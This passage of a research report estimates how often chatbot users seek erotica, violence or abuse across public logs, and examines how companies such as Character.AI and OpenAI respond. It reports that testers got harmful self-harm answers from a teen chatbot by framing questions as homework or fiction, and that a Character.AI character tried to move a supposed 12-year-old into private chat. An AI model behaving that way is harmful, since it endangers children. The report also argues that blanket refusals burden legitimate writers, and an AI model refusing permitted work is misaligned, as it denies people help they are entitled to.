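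The 300 people who donated their ChatGPT records to InVivoGPT, a dataset from Karnam and colleagues, averaged about 460 conversations over nearly two years. That is about 235 a year, more than four times the average in the Rutgers panel. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to take part. About half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain or France, and 61 percent were men.

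InVivoGPT's main advantage over WildChat is that people wrote most of the messages before they knew about the study. People with embarrassing chat histories could still decline to take part, and $5 for their conversations may not have been enough to change their minds.

Karnam and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the main topic of each conversation, then grouped the descriptions into 40 topics. Health was again the most common topic, at 10.1 percent of conversations, almost exactly the Rutgers figure. Role-play was third at 6.4 percent, and mental health was fourth at 5.7 percent.

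That makes role-play sixteen times as common as in OpenAI's study. Part of the difference may come from the labels, because OpenAI's model could class a collaborative story as fiction where GPT-4o labeled it role-play. A few enthusiasts among 300 heavy users could also have raised the total substantially. Role-play may also become more common the longer people use ChatGPT. Its share was 186 percent higher in conversations with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5, although either the change in model or a change in users' habits could explain the increase.

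GPT-4o also classified each turn by the role the user gave ChatGPT. It labeled 47.6 percent of turns as adviser, 38.1 percent as assistant and 14.2 percent as companion. "Companion" means that the user treats ChatGPT roughly as an equal in a social or empathetic exchange, which would include a friendly chat about a bad day. Role-play accounted for 43.3 percent of companion use and mental health for 24.3 percent. Companion turns made up 35.2 percent of voice turns, compared with 13.7 percent of other turns.

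The 14.2 percent depends heavily on the most talkative donors. When Karnam and colleagues calculated the share for each person and averaged the results, it was 5.7 percent in May 2024 and 9.1 percent in mid-2025. Nearly 70 percent of participants had at least one companion turn in a month by mid-2025, up from about 40 percent, but the average share gives a much better idea of how a typical donor spends their time with ChatGPT. Both the average and the 70 percent are approximate, since GPT-4o's labels for these roles matched the human ones only 72 percent of the time.

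### Do company reports leave out erotica?

Gupta and colleagues found that one in ten English WildChat conversations sought explicit material, and they complain that company reports leave out erotic use. This is true of OpenAI's usage data, which has a label for cooking and recipes but none for sexual content. The announcement of the company's latest data, *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), concentrates on 165 kinds of work activity. OpenAI could easily fill the gap by running its own moderation classifier on the million messages a month in its usage data.

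The complaint is less fair to Anthropic, which did publish a figure for sexual role-play and explained why it was low. But Anthropic excluded stories, so most written erotica would be missing.

Refusals may keep demand down, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the companies are hiding an enormous demand. People who want a sex scene have little reason to stay with a chatbot that won't write one when they can find another that will. Their leaving would fit the pattern on OpenRouter, where role-play is far more common on open-weight models than on Anthropic's. But refusals don't stop everyone from asking, and the WildChat figure includes requests that ChatGPT refused.

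Erotica may also be much rarer among ordinary users than in WildChat. The best evidence that the two groups differ comes from the Australian study, which applied OpenAI's labels to WildChat. Self-expression made up 16.7 percent of WildChat conversations, compared with 7.5 percent of messages in OpenAI's data. Fiction made up 8.5 percent of WildChat conversations, even without those flagged as toxic. Since the labels are the same, the gap in self-expression must come mainly from who used the service and how the researchers sampled it.

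Some of those users may have been automated, however. Self-expression stayed below 10 percent for most of 2023 and 2024, then jumped to 34 percent in January 2025 and 60 percent in June. The researchers interpret this as people turning to ChatGPT for more personal conversations. But automated role-play prompts had already begun to flood WildChat by then, so the increase is poor evidence that Australians' habits changed unless it remains after those prompts are removed.

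One can at least estimate an upper limit for erotic stories on ChatGPT. Writing of all kinds made up 28.1 percent of messages in the 2025 study, and UNU reports that in two-thirds of these, people wanted ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise modify their own text. New writing was therefore about 9.4 percent of messages. If all of it had been fiction, and if 27 percent of that had been explicit, as in WildChat, the result would be:

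28.1 percent × 1/3 × 0.27 ≈ 2.5 percent

The true share of new erotic stories is probably well below that, because new writing also includes emails, essays and cover letters. The estimate leaves out role-play, sexual images and requests to improve users' own erotica, but it would take a lot of those to reach the 10 percent that Gupta and colleagues found in WildChat. Even half a percent of ChatGPT messages would be more than 12 million a day.

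## Why do the estimates differ so much, and which should be believed?

The estimates differ partly because researchers use different classifiers and count different things. In the same ShareChat conversations, OpenAI's classifier flagged 2.9 percent of user turns, while Detoxify flagged one or both sides in 10.6 percent of conversations. Estimates from different logs differ further because the logs cover different users and the services have different rules. Most of the published figures are reasonable measures of what the researchers counted, but problems arise when people apply them to something else.

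### Turns, conversations and users

Counting conversations instead of turns more than doubles the flagged share. When Yan and colleagues counted only what users wrote, OpenAI's classifier flagged 2.9 percent of turns but 6.8 percent of conversations. Detoxify flagged 4.1 and 9.7 percent. If OpenAI's flags were spread randomly across turns, a conversation of average length (4.6 turns) would have a 13 percent chance of containing at least one. The actual share is about half that because flagged turns cluster in the same conversations and most conversations are shorter than average.

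A few very active users can make the difference far larger. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users in a month:

- 980 light users each hold five conversations of two turns. Thirty of these users make one sexual request each.
- 20 heavy users each hold 100 conversations of ten turns. Half of their conversations are sexual, with eight sexual requests in each.

| What is counted | Sexual share | Share without the 20 heavy users |
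|---|---|---|
| User turns | 27% (8,030 of 29,800) | 0.3% |
| Conversations | 15% (1,030 of 6,900) | 0.6% |
| Users with at least one sexual request | 5% (50 of 1,000) | 3.1% |
| Average of each user's own share of conversations | 1.6% | 0.6% |

The last row gives the share of each person's conversations that is sexual, averaged over all people. That share is 50 percent for a heavy user, 20 percent for each of the thirty light users, and zero for everyone else. Keeping one random conversation per user gives the same result on average. Sampling WildChat this way lowered its share of fiction from 34 to 7.1 percent.

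If the 20 heavy users move to another service, the share of turns falls from 27 percent to almost nothing, while the share of users falls only from 5 to 3 percent. A figure based on turns is therefore a poor measure of how many people want something.

In real logs, too, a small share of users produces a disproportionate share of conversations, though how much depends on the definition of a heavy user. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 211,414 WildChat conversations that open with a request. The 2,032 users with at least ten conversations over at least 15 days accounted for 28 percent of those conversations. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, and only 837 of the 2.6 million users in the larger release qualified. A random sample of 300 of these averaged 418 conversations each. If the others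 were similar, 0.03 percent of users produced about 7 percent of all conversations.

Fiction seems even more concentrated among a few users, since about 200 people had more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations in the first WildChat release. Estimates for fiction, and probably for erotica, therefore depend unusually heavily on whether a study counts conversations or people.

Repeated messages also distort estimates that count turns. In the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zeng and colleagues found that 37 percent of flagged turns were exact copies of earlier ones. Such estimates give one person pasting the same prompt fifty times as much weight as fifty people each sending a different one.

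### What classifiers miss and what they wrongly flag

In the first WildChat release, at least one of two classifiers, OpenAI's and Detoxify, flagged 10.5 percent of user turns, but both flagged only about 3.7 percent. A researcher who counts every flag will therefore report a rate almost three times as high as one who counts only the turns flagged by both.

Detoxify and OpenAI's classifier measure different things. The Detoxify flags in WildChat and ShareChat depend on its score for general toxicity, which covers rude or disrespectful language, while OpenAI's classifier also flags sexual content that is politely worded. Detoxify can therefore flag a programmer's message for swearing about a bug but miss a love scene with no rude language. In ShareChat, Detoxify flagged a user message in more conversations than OpenAI's classifier did (9.7 versus 6.8 percent), but a chatbot reply in fewer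 (3.0 versus 5.8 percent). Detoxify also supports only some languages, so Yan and colleagues had to leave out about 27 percent of the data when they used it.

Disagreement between two tools doesn't show which is right. For that, someone has to read the messages, as Lin and colleagues did for ToxicChat. They judged about 7 percent of the messages toxic and tested several existing tools against their own labels. From each tool's precision and recall, one can work out roughly what share it would have reported for the same messages:

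| Tool | Precision | Recall | Share it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's classifier (2023) | 84.3% | 11.7% | 1.0% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 2.1% |

The choice of tool alone can therefore change the result tenfold, and all three would have greatly underestimated toxicity. A fourth tool, HateBERT, would have greatly overestimated it. It caught 77 percent of the toxic messages, but 94 percent of its flags were wrong. All four tools date from 2023 or earlier, so these results don't show how well current ones perform.

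If the precision and recall are known, one can correct a flagged share:

true share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the items that the classifier missed.

This formula turns the 10 percent of English WildChat conversations that Gupta and colleagues labelled explicit into about 12 percent. But the correction depends on only 300 hand-labelled conversations. The published precision (0.84) and recall (0.69) would fit a sample with 39 explicit conversations, where the model found 27, missed 12 and wrongly flagged 5 others. The correction would then come from a net difference of seven conversations. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is between about 10 and 15 percent.

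Applying the same correction to another service would also be a mistake. In WildChat, these figures imply that the model wrongly flags about 1.8 percent of conversations that aren't explicit. On a service where only 1 percent of conversations are explicit, the model would correctly flag 0.7 percent of all conversations and wrongly flag another 1.8 percent. Its precision would drop from 84 to 28 percent. Applying the WildChat correction to the resulting 2.5 percent would give an estimate of 3 percent, three times the true share. Researchers therefore need to check a new sample by hand for each log, especially where the content is rare.

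Some requests have no clear correct label. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), which uses WildChat to study how people generate stories, describes many prompts that fall between body humour and eroticism and are hard to label. Two careful readers can label these differently and so calculate different precisions for the same classifier.

### Who is in the log

WildChat's flagged share is about twice ShareChat's, even with the same classifier and unit. None of the public logs represents ordinary users of a mainstream service. WildChat's free, anonymous access suits people who don't want erotica connected to their name. Trying to provoke a model was part of the appeal of the website behind LMSYS-Chat-1M. ShareChat contains only conversations that people chose to publish, often on Reddit, Discord or X.

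*Adopt ≠ Adapt*, by Hicke and Tomlinson, provides the best direct comparison of WildChat with a mainstream service, Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Using Copilot conversations from April to September 2024, they sampled about 250 users who had been active on one day, 250 on two days, and so on up to 50 days or more. This gave them 812,650 conversations from 11,905 users. A language model assigned each conversation to one of thirty subjects, including "adult", which meant that the user was looking for pornography or trying to produce it.

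In Copilot, 0.6 percent of light users' conversations were labelled adult, compared with about 0.3 percent for users active on 11 to 25 days and about 0.2 percent for heavier users. Each person counts equally in these averages, as in the last row of the invented example, so a few people with many adult conversations can't dominate them.

The heaviest users of Copilot were less likely than light users to ask for pornography, and more likely to ask for help with programming or professional writing. WildChat's mix of subjects was closer to that of heavy Copilot users than to that of light ones (0.19 versus 0.28, where 0 means an identical mix). But this similarity can't explain why WildChat contains so much erotica. Free, anonymous access probably attracted people who wanted a lot of it.

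The Copilot figures are probably too low as a measure of all sexual requests. Each conversation had only one label, and the model could have labeled an erotic story as creative writing or a flirtation as small talk. But all creative writing made up only 3.5 percent of light Copilot users' conversations, so that category can't contain much erotica. Creative writing made up 21.6 percent among light WildChat users, even though Hicke and Tomlinson used the open version of WildChat, which leaves out flagged conversations.

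They also had to deal with automated traffic in WildChat. Removing the repeated templates shrank the spikes in the later data by more than half, but the numbers of users and conversations were still implausibly high, so for their main analysis they kept the templates and dropped all data from September 2024 onwards.

To exclude shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson also removed any internet address with more than 161 conversations or with more than three countries, states or languages. This removed only 3,099 addresses, but they accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the open version. The filter is sensible for studying typical users, but it would also remove a fan fiction enthusiast who had held 750 conversations from one address, and such people produced most of the fiction. A study that removes them will therefore reach very different conclusions about WildChat from one that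 keeps them, though both can be right.

Differences between people also seem to matter more than changes in each person's habits. Over the six months, individual Copilot users changed little on measures such as sentence length. The user population changed about three times as much, mainly because newcomers behaved differently, and the difference between heavy and light users was about ten times as large as the change in individuals. If a service's share of sexual requests doubles in a year, it is most likely because different people have started using it.

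Samples of people who use chatbots for companionship produce some of the highest figures. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) examined dialogues from human–AI relationships and found that 26.78 percent contained content with a harm score above 0.5, which it calls "extremely harmful". Users usually introduced this content. But if the score works as OpenAI's does, it measures how likely a message is to belong to a category such as sexual content, so a tender sex scene between two adults could score close to 1. The 26.78 percent is therefore mainly evidence that sexual or hostile language is common in these relationships, not a measure of how many dialogues harmed somebody.

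### What the published logs leave out

A public log can also leave out some of what users sent. According to the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full*, the team removed all conversations that OpenAI's classifier had flagged for sexual content involving minors. This reduced the dataset from 4,804,190 conversations to 4,743,336, a drop of 60,854, or 1.3 percent.

This number is large, but we can't tell from it how many people were looking for abuse material. The classifier may flag stories about high school characters, and nobody has published its precision for this category in WildChat. Scripts or a few heavy users could also have sent many of the messages. Even so, researchers who use the "full" version can't see any of this demand.

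The open version, which has its own *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M*, also leaves out all the remaining flagged conversations, and the team has removed some users' conversations at their request. Two studies of "WildChat" may therefore use noticeably different data, depending on which version they downloaded and when.

### Requests that people stop making

A chatbot log records what people ask for once they have some idea of what they can get. Someone who can't get a sex scene may try again, ask for something milder or leave for another service. Only trying again adds another sexual request to the log.

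Suppose a user would have sent twenty messages to develop an erotic story but gives up after two refusals. The number of flagged turns falls by 90 percent, while the number of flagged conversations and users stays the same. If the user doesn't return the following month, all three are zero for that month. Refusals therefore reduce turns first and users later, which is another reason a permissive service can have a very high share of flagged turns without many more interested users.

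But refusals can also produce flagged messages. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the odds that a user's next message would match a word pattern for mistreatment were 1.97 times as high after a refusal as after other replies, and the odds of a harassment or hate flag were 1.84 times as high. After Zeng and colleagues accounted for whether the user's previous message had been flagged, the ratios were still 1.72 and 1.60. The mistreatment patterns include jailbreaks and pressing for sexual content, so many of the matches are probably from users who kept pushing after a refusal. A user who argues with a chatbot for ten messages can therefore leave more flagged messages than one who gets the requested content immediately.

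No published study of chatbot logs seems to have measured how many people give up. The closest evidence is an experiment on factual questions, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which 599 people rated a chatbot's replies over 18 interactions. Some replies were correct, some were false, and in most groups some were refusals. Participants were least satisfied with the refusals, preferring even the false answers, which they recognised as less accurate. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent.

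This makes it plausible that people leave a chatbot that often refuses them, but the experiment gave participants no other chatbot to switch to, and none of them asked for erotica. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pasch in which users also gave lower ratings to refusals made on ethical grounds.

Harassment and hate flags varied thirteenfold between models on the one website logged in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which suggests the effect could be large. But that variation reflects both people avoiding strict models and people seeking out permissive ones, and the two can't be separated using the log. People ask for more sexual content where they expect to get it, so demand for it has no single true level, and estimates from Copilot and from an uncensored model can both be correct.

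### Which source to use

The right source depends on the question:

- **How many people want this?** The best sources count people, or average over them, and cover ordinary users. The Copilot sample does this for pornography. The Rutgers panel and the chat histories that Karnam and colleagues collected could do it for other categories, but neither has published such figures.
- **How much of a service's computing goes to it?** This requires tokens or turns from the provider's own records, such as OpenRouter's. Here it would be a mistake to remove heavy users, because the provider has to process all of their requests.
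- **What kinds of things do people ask for?** WildChat is the best public source, since researchers can read the conversations. They need the full version, and the team doesn't give access to people who offer only a vague reason. It doesn't matter much for this purpose that the users are unusual, as long as nobody turns the examples into percentages for the public.

For the four categories, the evidence supports the following ranges:

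| Category | Where | Range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Mainstream assistants | 0.2–2.5% of conversations or messages | Low |
| Sexual | WildChat (English) | 10–15% of conversations | High for this log, low for any other |
| Sexual | LMSYS-Chat-1M (English) | at least 2–3% of user turns | Moderate |
| Violent | Public logs | at least 0.2–0.9% of conversations | Low |
| Manipulative | Anywhere | no usable estimate | None |
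| Abusive text on request | LMSYS-Chat-1M (English) | about 1% of user turns | Moderate |
| Insults and threats to the chatbot | LMSYS-Chat-1M (English) | 0.1–0.2% of user turns | Moderate |

The low end of the range for mainstream assistants comes from heavy Copilot users, and the high end is the upper limit for new erotic stories on ChatGPT. The range mixes units and leaves out sexual images. Anthropic's figure of less than 0.1 percent falls below it because that figure covers only role-play. The true share for a typical assistant is probably closer to the low end, since the high end assumes that every piece of new writing on ChatGPT is fiction.

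The figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M is based on the 2.58 percent of English user turns that OpenAI's classifier flagged as sexual. The figure is more likely too low than too high, because the same generation of the classifier missed so much in ToxicChat.

The violence range covers any depiction of violence, including sword fights in novels. It can't be used to estimate how common violent threats or plans are, and there is no rate for those. The lower end comes from *sharetrawl*, where a language model judged how harmful each conversation was and probably rated most violent stories as harmless.

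The estimates of abuse are more reliable as orders of magnitude than as exact figures. The estimate of 0.90 percent for broadly defined mistreatment of the chatbot has a 95 percent interval of 0.82 to 0.99 percent, but this doesn't account for messages that both detectors missed. Zeng and colleagues also warn that rates from a website for testing models don't apply to ordinary assistants. The rate among ordinary users may well be lower, because people using a chatbot to plan a holiday have less reason to insult it than people testing its limits.

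## How does this demand shape what companies build?

Character.AI has 12 million monthly users, who typically spend two hours a day on the service, according to a court filing about the company's bankruptcy cited in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). Demand this intense gives a company good reason to build for it, but doesn't guarantee a profit. Since October 2025, legal risk and worries about minors have also led both Character.AI and OpenAI to hold back from meeting this demand.

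### What heavy users are worth

A small group of users produces a large share of chatbot use. About 200 people accounted for most of the fiction in the first WildChat release, and long role-play chats use a disproportionate amount of computing. It is harder to show that these users also bring in a large share of revenue.

Character.AI's accounts are the best evidence available. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the figures below in a court declaration, and the news site 404 Media reported them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises that report. The 2026 figures are averages for January to August.

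| Item | Per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, 2026 | about $7 million |
| Salaries and benefits, 2026 | about $2.5 million |
| Subscription revenue, best month | $2.8 million |
| Revenue from all sources, best month | $5.3 million |

In 2026, computing alone cost the company more each month than it had ever earned in a month, even though it had cut that cost by about half since 2024. With salaries, the monthly bill was about $9.5 million, $4.2 million more than its best month's revenue. These figures support the company's view that the business was unsustainable even without legal costs, though it says those costs contributed to the bankruptcy (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

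These figures don't show which users paid, but they allow a rough estimate of how profitable subscribers and other users are. If a subscription costs $10 a month, the peak of $2.8 million would represent 280,000 subscribers, or about 2 percent of 12 million users. If all 12 million chat for two hours a day, they produce about 720 million hours a month, so $7 million of computing comes to about one cent an hour. A subscriber who chatted for eight hours a day would cost about $2.40 a month and still be very profitable. A user who didn't subscribe would cost almost 60 cents a month on average and bring in nothing, unless they saw advertisements or bought something in the app.

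The true cost per hour may be higher. If the two-hour average covers only the days when people open the app, and they open it one day in four, an hour costs about four cents and the company barely breaks even on the eight-hour subscriber. But some of the computing bill presumably went to improving the models rather than running chats, which would lower the cost per hour.

On these numbers, heavy use helps the company if the user subscribes and hurts it otherwise. Character.AI added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Advertising changes the incentive, because an extra hour of chat from a non-subscriber now brings in revenue as well as adding computing costs. If advertisements brought in two cents an hour and computing cost one cent, the most profitable non-subscribers would be the people who found it hardest to stop. This is an inference from how advertising works,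 since the reported figures don't include revenue per hour.

Claims about retention also rest mostly on inference. Someone with a long-running story or an attachment to a character probably has more reason to come back than someone who wanted a recipe. Switching to another service also means losing the shared history. This should make companion users unusually loyal, but only a company's own records could confirm it.

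Companion apps as a whole took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as in the first quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). That averages $50 million a month, and Character.AI's best month would be about a tenth of that. Other companies may have found a way to profit from companionship, but revenue figures alone aren't enough to tell.

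General assistants have less incentive to serve this demand. On Microsoft's Copilot, the heaviest users asked for pornography less often than light users. ChatGPT passed 800 million weekly users without offering erotica. If OpenAI had earned all of companion apps' mobile revenue in early 2026, it would have gained about 19 cents per weekly user for the quarter.

### Does a service that refuses lose its users?

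Users who want these interactions could easily leave a strict service for a permissive one, and role-play is far more common on open-weight models than on Anthropic's. This difference doesn't show that users switched, because it comes from comparing different groups of users at one time. To measure switching, researchers would have to follow the same people across services.

Character.AI comes closest to a before-and-after case. Kieserman and colleagues, who collected their data between April and August 2025, describe a platform with more than 20 million active users. In late October 2025 the company announced that it would ban everyone under 18, and a year later the court filing put monthly users at 12 million. That would be a fall of 40 percent, but the two figures may be based on different definitions of an active user.

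The ban is an obvious explanation, since teenagers were a big part of the audience, but the company had also moved to cheaper computing, replaced its own models with adapted open-weight ones and introduced advertisements. 404 Media described the result as "enshittification", slang for a product getting worse as its owner tries to extract more money from it. Adults may have left because the characters became duller. We also can't tell where the missing users went, and some may have simply stopped.

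The business was already unhealthy well before the ban, because computing had cost far more than the company's best month's revenue since at least 2024.

### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, saying the company should "treat adult users like adults" (Thurrott, *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*). When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). According to TechSpot, Altman distinguished allowing written erotica from turning ChatGPT into a pornography generator, and the feature was due in the first quarter of 2026.

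OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's "adult mode" twice, and on March 25, 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from staff, investors and advisers, who worried that sexual chats could encourage unhealthy attachment and that minors would get access. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, says the company's advisers had warned of serious harm, including suicides linked to chatbots.

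OpenAI itself gave milder reasons. It said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). TechSpot adds that the company wanted to concentrate on other products, the reason it also gave for closing its video app Sora that week. These reasons are compatible with the reported revolt, because a company that is cutting products will probably start with those its own staff and investors dislike.

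In September 2026 the plan still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI has postponed the feature but has never said that adults shouldn't have it.

The episode fits the commercial estimate above. Erotica would probably have been a small part of ChatGPT's use, while a scandal involving a child could have damaged the whole company. A specialist companion service has more reason to keep romance, because it may have little else to sell.

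### Grok and pictures of real people

xAI has gone further than OpenAI in serving sexual demand. TechSpot contrasts ChatGPT with Grok, which is known for its "Spicy mode" and looser guardrails. By March 2026, as Thurrott notes, people had used Grok to "nudify" photographs of real people, including children.

Altman's argument for treating adults like adults doesn't cover fake nude pictures of real people. A fake nude of a colleague harms her even if she has never used the app, and verifying that the user is an adult doesn't establish that she consented. A love scene between fictional characters doesn't raise this problem because it involves only the reader.

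Companies can still easily confuse the two kinds of request in their policies. Both count as "adult content", so a company that loosens its rules for one may accidentally loosen them for the other. It would be safer to have a separate rule that bans sexual images of identifiable people, whatever the user's age. That rule would also have to cover written stories about real people, where the boundary is harder to draw because a satirical sketch about a president and an erotic story about a classmate both use a real name.

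### How OpenAI restricts ChatGPT for teenagers

In August 2026, five months after shelving erotica for adults, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI enrols every user it detects as under 18, and that this version may not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. It also has tighter limits on violence, explicit sexual content, self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous activities.

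*OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) presents the launch of a stricter ChatGPT for teenagers as an admission that OpenAI knows its chatbot is harmful, can fix it and prefers the profits from adults. But a stricter version doesn't prove that the ordinary one is harmful, since a violent thriller can be wrong for a 13-year-old and fine for a parent. Elgan has a better case about chatbots suggesting that they are conscious or have feelings for the user. If that is misleading for a teenager, it could also mislead a lonely adult.

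In October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed tests in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports from the same tests that some guardrails didn't work as promised.

### What each design tool can and can't do

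Refusal is the simplest tool, and it mainly burdens people who have done nothing wrong. A novelist writing about an abusive marriage needs the husband to be frightening, and she can't use the scene if the chatbot makes him apologise or breaks off to recommend a helpline. On Reddit, far more Character.AI users complained about too little sexual content than about too much.

A blanket ban on explicit content can block many legitimate requests to stop a few harmful ones. Suppose a company receives 20,000 requests for explicit content, of which 100 are ones it has good reason to block and 19,900 are for ordinary adult fiction. A filter that catches 90 percent of the bad requests and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the others would stop 90 bad requests and refuse 995 legitimate ones. Refusing everything would stop the remaining 10 bad requests but also refuse another 18,905 legitimate ones.

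Whether stopping those ten people justifies a blanket rule depends on what they would produce. Many people would accept the rule if it prevented sexual material involving children, but it is very hard to justify if the material would be merely tasteless. The calculation also leaves out that at least some of the ten would go to another service.

Age estimation is meant to avoid the choice by separating adults from minors, but it can mistake either group for the other. Suppose that 50 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are under 18, and that the system recognises 90 percent of them. It would treat five million minors as adults. If it also mistook 3 percent of the adults for minors, 22.5 million adults would get the teenage version. If OpenAI treated more doubtful cases as under 18, it would let fewer minors through but restrict more adults. The percentages are invented, but at this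 scale even a good system makes millions of errors, so the OECD summary's warning that millions of minors could reach explicit content is plausible.

A company can ask adults to prove their age instead of guessing it. This makes a separate adult mode much safer for children, but it ties a verified identity to a record of someone's sexual fantasies. People who chose WildChat because it needed no account would presumably stay away. The users with the most to lose from exposure, such as a gay man in a country where he could be arrested, have the strongest reason to avoid the verified service and use one with no checks.

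Rules for characters are meant to control what a chatbot claims to be. They are relatively easy to write for ChatGPT, where one company decides how the assistant behaves. On Character.AI, users write the characters. They must supply a name and an opening greeting, and can add a description and a longer definition. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that a basic keyword filter checks this text, but it can't detect a predatory character whose description contains no forbidden words.

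Filtering the conversation has a similar weakness. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test from the bankruptcy filings in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old. During a sexual exchange with a character who claimed to be 21, Character.AI filtered one of the character's messages, and the character responded by trying to move the supposed child to a private chat. The filter evaluated only a single message, but the whole situation was dangerous. Ending the conversation and checking the character would have done more good.

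Kieserman and colleagues found that Character.AI users disagreed about whether the platform, the character's creator or the person chatting is responsible for unwanted replies. An earlier study they cite found that users of Replika, where the company supplies the companion, tended to blame the developers. In both cases, the company has the most control because only it can change the model and the filter for everyone.

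Crisis routing means noticing that a user may be in danger and bringing in a person or a support service. For example, ChatGPT can alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's. Software looks for signs of self-harm or disordered eating, and a small team of reviewers decides whether to send the alert. The parent doesn't see the conversation, so the teenager still has some privacy to ask embarrassing questions.

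Brinsa describes a test of this by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group. In October 2026 its researchers created four accounts for supposed 13-year-olds, in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland, and linked each to a parent's account. They used each account to ask the same 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. They judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41 percent) harmful. They then spent up to 20 minutes on each of the other 71 questions trying to get a harmful answer, often by presenting the question as homework or fiction. This raised the total to 98 (82 percent).

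The British and Irish parents received warnings within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received none, though the researchers checked for at least five days. No parent received a warning about eating disorders. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the researchers don't apply their method consistently across AI products.

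Four accounts are too few to estimate how often alerts fail, and 82 percent isn't the rate at which ordinary teenagers get harmful answers, because most don't press for 20 minutes. The test does show that the same questions can trigger an alert in one case and not in another. Findings from a team connected with Common Sense Media may explain why. The team got an alert about disordered eating in September, but alerts arrived only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive history. On new accounts linked to a parent, a tester could discuss suicide or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering one. Waiting for a pattern reduces false alarms, but it misses a child who needs urgent help during their first conversation about suicide.

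A teenager can get dangerous instructions from a chatbot by saying they are for homework or fiction, but a chatbot that refuses all such requests also refuses novelists who need help with a scene. Companies can partly solve this by allowing the emotional content and withholding usable detail. For example, the chatbot could write a scene in which a character takes an overdose without naming the dose.

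Limits on session length restrict time instead of content. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Quiet Hours, which let a parent block access at set times. The version for teenagers adds Study Hours, during which ChatGPT guides students towards an answer without giving it. Neither feature helps adults who want to use ChatGPT less.

A time limit would cost a companion service little if the people it affected paid nothing, and by the rough estimate above, it would reduce computing use. Once advertisements make each hour of use profitable, the same limit reduces revenue. A limit can also interrupt a distressed user mid-conversation or send someone to a rival app for the rest of the night, so a gentle reminder may sometimes work better than cutting off access.

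### Lawsuits and regulators

Legal and regulatory pressure on Character.AI has risen sharply. Several families have sued the company, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Kieserman and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was investigating several companion platforms. Regulators have also pushed Character.AI towards age verification. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" for its difficulties.

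The Kentucky Attorney General alleges in a complaint that the company designed its characters to entice children, putting engagement before their wellbeing. The complaint cites characters from children's programmes such as *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. The commercial estimate above shows that the company stood to gain from engagement, especially after it introduced advertising, but it doesn't show that the company designed characters for this purpose. To show that, the state would need evidence such as internal documents or product tests.

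Business partners also apply pressure. The same complaint quotes Disney's demand that Character.AI remove all Disney characters because some chatbots were "sexually exploitive" and damaged Disney's reputation. A company that depends on licensed characters, investors and advertisers can lose more from one such dispute than it gains from a few thousand enthusiastic users.

Character.AI has argued that liability would also restrict its users. In June 2025 it sought permission to appeal immediately against a federal court's order, arguing that users have a First Amendment right to receive information from generative AI. MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025) reports the company's position that the order could affect millions of Americans' access to such information. This argument would help protect the company from lawsuits, but it could still be right.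 If courts made companies liable for every dark story that a chatbot helped to write, many companies would block such stories altogether. However, a court could protect adult fiction and still hold a company responsible for failing to act when a child says he wants to die.

### Who gets the conversations when a companion company fails?

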